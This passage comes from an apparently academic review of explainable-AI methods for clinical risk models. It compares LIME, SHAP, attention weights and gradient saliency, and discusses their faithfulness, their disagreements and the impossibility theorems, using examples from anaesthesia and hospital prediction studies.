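If the software changes each feature independently, some of the artificial patients could not exist. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, give the example of a person 2 metres tall who weighs 40 kg. They were describing plots that vary one feature at a time, but LIME can produce the same combination. The model's output for such a person is extrapolation, as with independent replacement in SHAP, and LIME uses that output directly to fit its coefficients.

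Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how well the surrogate matches the model on the artificial patients and show the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. A LIME chart should show clinicians this number, because a low value means the bars describe the model poorly even for patients similar to this one.

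A high R² is weaker reassurance, because it measures the average match over the whole neighbourhood, which includes people quite unlike the patient. In the blood pressure table, R² rises from 0.56 to 0.73 as the range widens, while the line's prediction for the patient moves further from the correct 5%. Showing the surrogate's prediction for the patient next to the model's helps, since 13.3% beside 5% is a plain warning. A high R² also can't reveal impossible patients in the neighbourhood, because the software calculates it on those same patients.

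Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to show which words affected each prediction. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the method works on text, where removing a word usually leaves something like a real review. It provides little evidence about how LIME handles blood pressure and creatinine, which are continuous and correlated.

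Published clinical studies rarely include enough detail to check any of this. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies that explained models of health records, and only one of those using SHAP or LIME reported the settings the developers had chosen.

### LIME compared with SHAP

SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the baseline, but LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to do so, and the surrogate may not even reproduce the original model's prediction for the patient, as the table shows. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that this makes it hard to check whether a LIME explanation is complete.

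LIME and kernel SHAP are still closely related, since both are weighted regressions that differ mainly in their weights. With four features, kernel SHAP gives the same weight to a combination that keeps one of the patient's values as to one that keeps three, while LIME gives more weight to the one that keeps three because it is closer to the patient.

These weights suit different questions. If 30% of the background patients have a pressure below 65 mmHg, the average prediction is 11%, and SHAP gives the blood pressure of the patient at 70 mmHg a weight of −6 percentage points. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives it zero. Both answers are correct, because her pressure explains why her predicted risk is below average, and a small change in it would not alter the prediction. But the anaesthetist would most like to know that the patient is 5 mmHg above the point where predicted risk jumps,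 and neither answer shows this.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also ran LIME on the heart-disease patient from their SHAP waterfall plot. In both charts, the slope of the ST segment on the electrocardiogram raises the predicted risk, by 0.14 in SHAP and 0.19 in LIME. The largest reduction in SHAP comes from chest pain type, at −0.15, but that feature contributes only −0.02 in LIME. The largest reduction in LIME comes from the absence of angina during exercise, at −0.13. A cardiologist would probably start by discussing different factors depending on which chart she saw.

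Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest LIME where Shapley values take too long to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees using 5,000 artificial cases, though about ten minutes for a large image network. For boosted trees, however, speed gives little reason to choose LIME over the exact tree version of SHAP. Running 5,000 artificial patients through the kidney-failure model's 2,300 trees would take up to 57.5 million branch decisions, roughly 30 times the bound for SHAP. This comparison is rough because the two methods' steps are not identical.

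### A test of trust, and a delirium display in German hospitals

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people distrust a bad model. They trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

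Lower trust was the right response here, which makes the result more interesting than a simple rise in confidence. But the same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so they might have changed some answers just by reconsidering them. Anybody could also recognise this fault in a picture, while a model's over-reliance on one laboratory result would be much harder to catch.

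One clinical use of LIME is in a hospital system that predicts delirium, a sudden and fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness. *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's model, a transformer trained separately at each of four German hospitals. The patients were adult inpatients of all kinds, but one hospital, a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, does much more heart surgery than the others, and two of its anaesthetists co-wrote the paper. The inputs include age group, previous diagnoses, drugs, vital signs, laboratory results sorted into low, normal and high, and terms that software extracts from the clinical notes.

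The system produces a score and labels it low risk below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and high above that. Beside the score, it shows the ten features that contributed most, according to a method adapted from LIME, along with the passages in the record they came from. These passages may be the most useful part of the display. Even without knowing anything about surrogate models, a physician who sees "confusion" in the list can check whether the note describes last night or an admission three years ago.

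Sun and colleagues describe LIME as measuring each feature's effect over partial versions of the input. If the software creates these versions by dropping entries from the record, the bar for a high creatinine reflects a comparison with a patient whose creatinine was not recorded, rather than one whose creatinine was normal. But dropping entries may reduce the problem of impossible patients, because the developers trained the model on many incomplete records as well as complete ones so that it would work early in a stay.

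The explanation can be no better than the prediction it accompanies. At the heart centre, the AUROC for delirium was 0.75 at the end of the admission day and 0.98 at discharge, which is too late for prevention. The developers attribute the gap to the shortage of clinical notes at the start of a stay, since terms from the notes were the most influential inputs.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022), evaluated the delirium, sepsis and kidney-injury models in daily use at three of the hospitals. It describes a surgical patient at the heart centre who had delirium on the first day after the operation. The centre's own model predicted a risk before surgery and a higher one afterwards. When the researchers ran the same record through the models from the other two hospitals, both predicted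 a risk before surgery but underestimated it afterwards. Even if a LIME chart had faithfully explained either model's postoperative prediction, that prediction would still have been too low.

The developers expected the display to help physicians "build confidence in the predicted results". The 2021 paper measured the models' accuracy but not the physicians' confidence, so it does not show whether the ten features changed anyone's trust, or whether the coloured alert alone would have done as well.

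### How often perioperative researchers use LIME

LIME is used much less often than SHAP. Of the 76 health-record studies in Caterson and colleagues' review, which covered work up to June 2023, 63 used SHAP and eight or nine used LIME (the review gives both figures). Only seven of the 76 were surgical. More recently, Wang and colleagues listed the main explanation methods in ten areas of anaesthesia, from low blood pressure during surgery to sedation in intensive care, and did not include LIME in any of them. They suggest its instability may be part of the reason.

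LIME still appears in surgical prediction, sometimes alongside SHAP. *Web-based machine learning application for interpretable prediction of prolonged length of stay* (2025) used both methods to explain predictions of a long hospital stay after surgery for lumbar spinal stenosis. *Factors to improve odds of success following medial opening-wedge high tibial osteotomy* (2024), on an operation that realigns the shin bone, put LIME charts for individual patients into a web application. Its developers called the predictions a proof of concept and advised against using them until further studies had validated them.

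## Attention weights as explanations of time-series models

SHAP and LIME mostly work by changing a model's inputs and recording its output, whereas attention weights are part of the model's own computation. In a neural network that makes a prediction from an hour of vital signs, an attention layer combines the 60 minutes of data using a weighted average. Developers can save the weights as the network runs, with almost no extra computation, and show them as colours along the anaesthetic record. An anaesthetist who sees minute 42 in dark red will probably conclude that something happening then raised the risk. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that conclusion is sound.

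### From scores to weights

The network first converts the readings at each time point into lists of numbers, called vectors. A transformer makes a key vector and a value vector for each time point, and a query vector for the position that is collecting information. Each time point gets a score for how well its key matches the query. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights:

$$s_t=\frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{m}},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{s_j}},\qquad c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t v_t$$

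Here *q* is the query, *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the key and value of time point *t*, *m* is the length of the key, and *T* is the number of time points. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Raising e to the power of each score makes it positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights α sum to one. The layer outputs *c*, the weighted average of the values.

Suppose three time points have scores of 1.61, 0 and 1.39. Raising e to these powers gives about 5, 1 and 4, and dividing each by their total of 10 gives weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Adding 3 to every score would leave the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A time point's weight can therefore fall just because another time point's score rose.

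Training adjusts how the network computes queries, keys and values, usually with accurate prediction as the only goal, so the resulting attention weights need not make sense to a clinician.

### Drawing the heat map

One set of weights over time gives a strip of colour, with the same shade for every vital sign in a given minute. *DeepSOFA* (2018), which predicts death in intensive care, extends this to a square grid. Each row is an hour at which the model makes a prediction, each column is an hour of data it can draw on, and the weights in a row sum to one. For one survivor, the weights highlighted only hours, so the developers went back to the raw record and found a fall in creatinine and a rise in urine output, which they took to be the reason for the prediction.

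A grid of minutes against vital signs needs weights for the vital signs as well as the minutes. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) names RETAIN, a 2016 model for patient records, as the best-known design that weights both time steps and individual features. An intensive care model described in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* gives each variable its own weights, which sum to one over the patient's stay. If a map shows these weights as colours, with one row per variable, the colours are hard to compare between rows. In a 14-day window, a variable weighted equally every day gets about 0.07 a day. It looks pale beside a variable with all its weight on one day, even if the prediction depends more on the first variable.

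### What the colours leave out

Suppose an attention layer combines three time points with values of 2, 2 and 8 (single numbers, for simplicity). With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the result is 1 + 0.2 + 3.2 = 4.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.2 + 1 + 3.2, which is also 4.4. The rest of the network receives the same number either way, so the predicted risk is the same, but the darkest square on the heat map of attention weights moves from the first time point to the second.

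Even the first map alone is misleading. Its darkest square is the first time point, which contributes 1 of the 4.4, while the third contributes 3.2. A weight sets how much of a value enters the average, but the contribution also depends on how large that value is.

Softmax weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. The map would use the same colour for a weight of 0.4 whether it fell on the minute when blood pressure collapsed or the minute when it recovered. Some designs avoid this, such as *MGP-AttTCN* (2019), which predicts sepsis. Its weights can be negative, so a raised heart rate appears as evidence for sepsis and another measurement can appear as evidence against it.

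The vector at minute 40 may also contain little about minute 40. In a recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory networks used for hypoxaemia, it is a running summary of everything up to then. In a transformer with several layers, each layer mixes the time points again. Suppose the first layer builds the vector for minute 40 from 70% of minute 10 and 30% of minute 40, and the second layer gives that vector a weight of 0.9. A map of the second layer shows 0.9 at minute 40, but if we simply multiply the weights, 0.63 of the total comes from minute 10 and only 0.27 from minute 40. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes more generally that the input to an attention module need not be the input to the model. Each transformer layer also usually computes several sets of weights, called heads, so the developer has to choose one or average them before drawing a map.

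### Saliency maps and SHAP values over time

A saliency map can look like an attention map, but its colours come from gradients. The gradient for a reading is the rate at which the prediction changes when that reading changes slightly. One common version multiplies the gradient by the reading. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the patient's actual input, then multiplies each average by the difference between the reading and its reference value. The results add up to the difference between the two predictions. SHAP values charted over time also have this additive property.

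The three-point example shows how much these displays can differ. The table treats 4.4 as the prediction and holds the weights fixed. For SHAP, it uses a reference value of 4 at every time point, which gives a baseline of 4.

| Time point | Value | Attention weight | Gradient × value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | +1.6 |
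| Total | | 1.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |

The attention map gives the most weight to the first time point, while SHAP and LIME give the most to the third. Only SHAP shows that the first two values lowered the result below what the reference values would have given.

If the weights are fixed, the gradient at each time point is its attention weight. The two sets of weights in the earlier example therefore describe a real difference, because raising the first value from 2 to 3 would add 0.5 to the output in one case and 0.1 in the other. In a working network, the weights match the gradients less closely, because changing a reading also changes the attention scores and the output of every later layer.

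Gradients and SHAP have their own weaknesses with time series. A gradient can be close to zero where the prediction has levelled off, even if a larger change in the reading would alter the prediction substantially. SHAP again feeds the model impossible inputs, in this case blood pressure traces that no patient would have.

Clinical papers sometimes use the word "attention" for displays that are not computed from attention weights. *Predicting intraoperative hypotension using deep learning with waveforms of arterial blood pressure* includes an "attention map" of the arterial and brain-wave traces of a patient with a predicted risk index of 66. The developers made the map with Grad-CAM, a gradient method for convolutional networks, which detect short patterns in a signal. *Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (2020) describes a network that does contain attention layers, but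 explains it with integrated gradients. Readers therefore need to know which calculation produced a coloured trace in order to interpret it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in neural networks that process text. Most of the text was film reviews, news and questions, but two tasks used hospital discharge summaries to identify diabetes and to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. The main networks were recurrent and processed each text in both directions.

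In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. For gradients, τ averaged 0.38 to 0.47 on the two medical tasks and only about 0.1 on a newsgroup task. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This fits their suspicion that the recurrent layers lowered the agreement, because those layers spread information from every word across all positions.

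They then shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and found that the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with the same prediction. The main exception was positive diabetes cases, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in the summary are decisive.

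Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights or searched by computer for new ones separately for each text, so the new weights did not come from the part of the network that normally computes them. The three-point example is open to the same objection. If the score at each time point depended only on its value, two time points with a value of 2 would always get equal weights, so they could not get 0.5 and 0.1 in either order. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

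They ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the network with all weights equal. For diabetes, the F1 score (which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct, 1 being perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On the two news tasks it barely changed, and they dropped those tasks because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
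- **New random starts.** They retrained the network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed a good deal from run to run, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a whole second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. For diabetes it matched the original F1 score of 0.775, with weights that differed by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Such rivals exist, but they were less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found.
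- **Borrowed weights.** They gave fixed weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's.

The film-review result is the best evidence in the last test, because the rival model predicted as well as the original but its weights were much worse guides. The diabetes result looks similar (0.753 against 0.503) but is weaker evidence, because that rival's own F1 score had dropped to 0.690. For anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's.

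Together, the two papers support the view that attention weights in these networks carry real information about which words matter and are not arbitrary. However, the weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance when the network is recurrent, and more than one set of weights can produce the same prediction. A dark square is therefore a reason to look at that part of the record, but not evidence that the prediction depended on it.

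It is unclear how far these results apply to the operating theatre, since neither team tested vital signs or transformers. Blood pressure usually changes little from one minute to the next, so moving weight between neighbouring minutes may change the output even less than moving it between words. The diabetes exception suggests that weights could be more informative when the prediction depends on one brief event than when it depends on a slow drift.

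*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which inputs mattered, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon, and notes that consistency between methods is a difficult test for other explanations too. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues treated attention as insufficient by itself and averaged it with gradients to identify the measurements behind a transformer's internal rules. On a heart disease data set, the internal rules had an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC was only 0.72 once the rules were translated into ordinary measurements. The researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of reducing such a rule to two conditions, so it does not show how well attention identifies the important measurements.

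### Attention in perioperative models

Attention models are still a small part of this field. Dong and colleagues reviewed 190 surgical studies, of which only 17 used physiological time series of any kind.

*Development and external validation of temporal fusion transformer models* (Kapral, Dibiasi and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that includes attention to forecast mean arterial pressure and predict low blood pressure during surgery. The trade publication OR Manager reports a test on over 80,000 cases, with forecasts up to seven minutes ahead. The error was 4 mmHg in internal tests and 7 mmHg in external validation, and the AUROC for a pressure below 65 mmHg was above 0.9. *Multitask Attention-Based Neural Network for Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 92.2% from monitor waveforms, compared with 90.9% for the best of three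 other networks.

*Transformer-based deep learning model for real-time prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 319,699 operations in China and validated on South Korean data. To explore how interpretable it was, the researchers simulated its alerts for ten operations and compared the predicted risk with the measured blood pressure. This comparison shows whether an alert comes at the right time, but not which readings triggered it.

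Wang and colleagues describe the attention weights of two models that estimate the depth of anaesthesia. One model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, and the other identified which earlier moments of a drug infusion most influenced the current estimate. The researchers call this genuine interpretability because the brain-wave pattern agrees with known physiology, but they warn that a high weight on one moment doesn't show that the moment caused the predicted depth. The agreement with physiology is reassuring about the model, but an attention map can look right to a physiologist and still describe the network's calculation badly.

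*Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed perioperative example. It used data from 111,888 operations at Barnes Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, with 56 variables recorded up to once a minute. The model uses attention to summarise short stretches of the operation, typically 30 minutes, and a recurrent layer to combine the summaries. The better of its two versions had AUROCs of 0.76 for delirium, 0.86 for pneumonia and 0.81 for kidney injury.

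Li and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate how much each summary affects the prediction for inputs close to the current patient's, then multiplied those estimates by the attention weights to get a signed contribution for every reading. They did not show the raw attention weights because the recurrent layer comes between those weights and the prediction.

To compare methods, they altered the 2,000 readings each method ranked highest and scored how far the prediction moved. Their own method scored 0.56, integrated gradients 0.27 and kernel SHAP 0.11. The plain attention weights of an older model, RAIM, scored 0.15, but this comparison is less direct because those weights explain a different network.

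One anaesthetist reviewed the displays for two operations, covering three variables over the last 100 minutes. In the first case, Li and colleagues' display highlighted the time when the patient received drugs affecting blood pressure and heart rate. Kernel SHAP highlighted a run of high respiratory rates that probably came from an instrument fault. The anaesthetist preferred the new display, but if the model did use the faulty readings, kernel SHAP correctly highlighted them, and a clinician would want to know. The anaesthetist did not see plain attention weights, and the review did not measure trust or decisions. Li and colleagues leave a full study of clinicians' understanding to future work.

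Clinicians have tested other kinds of explanation more often than attention weights. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 31 evaluations of explainable clinical systems with human participants, and over 80% of them used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Outside perioperative medicine, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) studied whether attention displays increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. The study considered only tasks where the weights agree well with other measures of importance, which should favour attention, and still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation.

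## Does the explanation describe the model accurately?

The argument for showing explanations to clinicians depends on the claim that they reveal how the model reaches its predictions. Faithfulness is the degree to which they do. It is easy to confuse with stability and plausibility. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the software's random seed, and plausible if it makes medical sense to a clinician.

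An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Imagine a model that receives 38 features but predicts kidney injury only from whether the patient had an arterial line, a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously. Anaesthetists tend to place these lines in sicker patients having longer operations, so the model ranks patients by risk fairly well. Those patients also tend to lose more blood and have more low blood pressure. Conditional averaging, the version of SHAP that assigns importance to features correlated with the ones a model uses, could therefore produce bars for blood loss and low blood pressure. An anaesthetist would probably accept this chart because both can damage the kidneys, but changing either input would not change the prediction. A faithful chart would have a single bar for the arterial line, which would look odd and give the anaesthetist a good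 reason to distrust the model.

Gambetti and colleagues describe a study in which developers emphasised the model's interpretability while clinicians looked for clinical plausibility. A clinician's approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model accurately. Stability is also weak evidence, because a chart that ranked age as the most important factor for every patient would be stable but often wrong.

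### Testing faithfulness by changing features

The usual test is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest, run the model again and measure how far the prediction moves. In the kidney example from the SHAP section, removing the hypotension lowers the predicted risk by 14 percentage points and removing the kidney disease lowers it by 16, while their SHAP values were 9 and 11. The SHAP values put the two features in the right order but understate the effect of removing each one, because removing either feature also removes the whole interaction that SHAP split between them.

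Like independent replacement, the test can produce combinations of readings that no patient could have when there are more features, because it changes one reading without changing related ones. Resetting systolic and mean pressure together avoids this, but someone has to decide which features to group.

The choice of replacement values also favours some methods over others. For example, a test that takes them from background patients measures almost the same thing as SHAP with independent replacement. In *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, an example from outside medicine, removing the features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 0.362 on average, compared with 0.469 for LIME's. According to the paper, these numbers should not be treated on their own as a measure of faithfulness.

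Another test, Remove and Retrain, trains a new model without the top-ranked features and measures how much performance drops. This avoids testing a model on impossible combinations of patient values. But if the researcher removes systolic pressure, the new model can learn nearly the same thing from mean pressure, so its performance may hardly drop even if the original model relied heavily on systolic pressure. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds the practical objection that people often use post hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model.

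### How often the methods disagree

Researchers lack a reliable test of faithfulness, but they can check whether different methods give the same explanation. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost all of the time, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To judge disagreement, the data scientists compared the top features, their order and their signs. They ignored differences in the raw numbers, which they did not consider comparable.

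The researchers turned these answers into six measures. To see how the measures differ, suppose SHAP lists kidney disease (raising the risk), hypotension (raising it) and age (lowering it), in that order, while LIME lists kidney disease, age and hypotension, all raising the risk.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
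| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The same two charts agree completely or mostly disagree, depending on the measure of agreement. A paper that reports only the overlap of the top features gives the highest figure.

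Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with seven features about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because the team calculated exact Shapley values for this data set and ran LIME until more samples made little difference. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which had 20 features, and worse still for news text, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. Photographs did not follow this pattern, since LIME and kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of the picture, but two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

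Agreement between explanation methods also varies widely on clinical data. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found a rank correlation of at most 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five features. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports that both methods ranked ejection fraction, diabetes and age in the top three, and calls these "indisputably the core predictors".

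Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In a linear model, if a patient's creatinine is average, SHAP shows no bar for it, but LIME may show a long one because it estimates something close to the coefficient. This may partly explain why, in the hepatitis study, the overlap was lowest for logistic regression (2.5 of five features on average) and highest for a random forest (4.0). Krishna and colleagues, however, suspected that disagreement grows with model complexity.

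SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong about the model, because both can test the model on the same impossible patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues reasonably say that agreement increases confidence that a feature is consistently influential, but it does not prove that the explanations are faithful. The heart failure result also concerns average importance, so it does not show that the two methods would agree about any one patient.

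### How data scientists chose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction. The participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. In disagreements involving kernel SHAP, they chose that method 67% of the time, compared with 7% for the gradient-times-input method.

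The participants' reasons for choosing one explanation over another had little to do with the model they were looking at. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met conflicting explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflicts and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Clinicians would be in a worse position because they rarely have a second explanation to compare.

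### A check against what happened to patients

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, tested SHAP and Deep Taylor decomposition on models that predict whether a patient on an adult ward at an Australian hospital will trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. Deep Taylor decomposition passes a neural network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert, such as blood pressure, breathing rate or oxygen saturation, so the researchers had something closer to a correct answer to compare the explanations with. For alerts the models had predicted correctly, they checked whether the top feature in the explanation matched the measurement that later triggered the alert.

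| Model and method | Top feature matched the trigger | Top feature was administrative | Match without those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

Administrative features, mainly length of stay, can never match a trigger. The last column is the first percentage divided by the share of cases that remain, and it agrees with the 75–80% that Brankovic and colleagues report and consider clinically relevant. Their judgment seems fair for the cases it covers, but a nurse using the boosted trees would still see an administrative feature at the top of more than a third of the charts.

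The benchmark measures whether the explanation points to the coming problem, which depends on the model as well as the explanation method, so the comparison also doesn't measure faithfulness. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, SHAP correctly ranked it first, and the benchmark counted a faithful explanation as a failure.

Brankovic and colleagues also measured how often all their methods agreed over five training runs. For the deterioration models, the methods agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. For models predicting children's readmission to hospital, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. This measure is strict because every method has to agree, but the results suggest that a clinician should put much less weight on the second and third bars than on the first. The researchers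 conclude that no explanation should guide treatment unless different models agree on it, changing the input changes the output, and the changed predictions fit what happens to real patients.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

An anaesthetist who sees that blood pressure contributes −6 percentage points may want to know whether a higher pressure would lower the predicted risk further. SHAP values cannot generally show this. For example, the patient from the LIME section has a predicted risk of 5% at 70 mmHg, against an average of 11%. Any model with those two figures and blood pressure as its only feature must give blood pressure a SHAP value of −6 percentage points, whether the predicted risk rises or falls at higher pressures.

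Two models could both meet this description even if predicted risk falls from 7% at 65 mmHg to 3% at 75 mmHg in one and rises from 3% to 7% over the same range in the other. Both predict 5% at 70 mmHg, and their predictions outside this range can be chosen so that the average is 11%. The bar is identical for both models, so it doesn't show whether a small rise in pressure would lower or raise the predicted risk.

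Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this to models with many features. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called Shapley's efficiency condition, means that the values sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would get in a model of its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, while LIME and plain gradients need not.

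Take any rule that uses such values to decide between two kinds of behaviour near a patient, for instance "a positive bar means that raising the feature raises the risk". Its sensitivity is the lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity is the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out in any model that does not. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

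A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule of this kind can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the patient's value, with some background patients outside that neighbourhood. The model class must be flexible enough to follow either behaviour near the patient and still vary freely elsewhere. Common neural networks meet this requirement, but linear models do not. Boosted trees predict in steps, so they do not fit the assumption as written, but the blood pressure example works just as well with steps as with slopes.

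Models trained on real data might behave better than the worst case among all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to determine whether raising a feature a little increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular data sets, LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better, probably because they also measure the effects of small changes. None of the tabular data sets contained patient records, and the team did not test boosted trees, so the size of the problem in perioperative models is unknown.

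Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Han and colleagues that, for any method that works by changing the inputs, there is some neighbourhood in which the explanation fails to match the model.

### Asking the model a precise question

Defenders of these methods can reply that SHAP was meant to divide the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the features, which it does exactly, and not to predict the effect of a small change. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reply, since replacing the features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages was an efficient way to lower an applicant's predicted risk. The theorem does not contradict that result, because it concerns small changes to a feature rather than replacement with its average.

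Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once someone has defined the question, the simplest way to answer it is often to run the model repeatedly and examine its outputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly.

Questions about one feature take much less computation to answer. To find out how the prediction depends on blood pressure, the software can keep the patient's other features fixed and run the model at every whole-number pressure from 60 to 90 mmHg, which takes 31 runs. Padmanabhan and colleagues call the resulting curve an individual conditional expectation plot. For the patient at 70 mmHg in the LIME section, it would show the predicted risk jumping from 5% to 25% just below 65 mmHg, a jump that neither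 her SHAP chart nor her LIME chart showed.

The plot is faithful to the model by construction, but like SHAP, it can include patients who could not exist and doesn't show what a treatment would do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations more modestly, as signals to use alongside other checks. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but because the agreement would come partly from the training, it would be weaker evidence that either explanation is right.

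### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of the many models a developer could have built. In the example of the hospital that records diabetes twice, one model might use the entry on the problem list and another the entry on the preoperative form. The two models would make identical predictions for every patient, but faithful explanations of them would attribute those predictions to different features.

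The same problem affects features that are correlated rather than identical, as clinical features usually are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. Retraining with a different random seed reverses the order of two interchangeable features half the time. The preprint reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public data sets. It recommends averaging the explanations of many good models and reporting a tie between features that the data cannot separate. An anaesthetist would lose little if a chart showed "low blood pressure" without specifying systolic or mean pressure.

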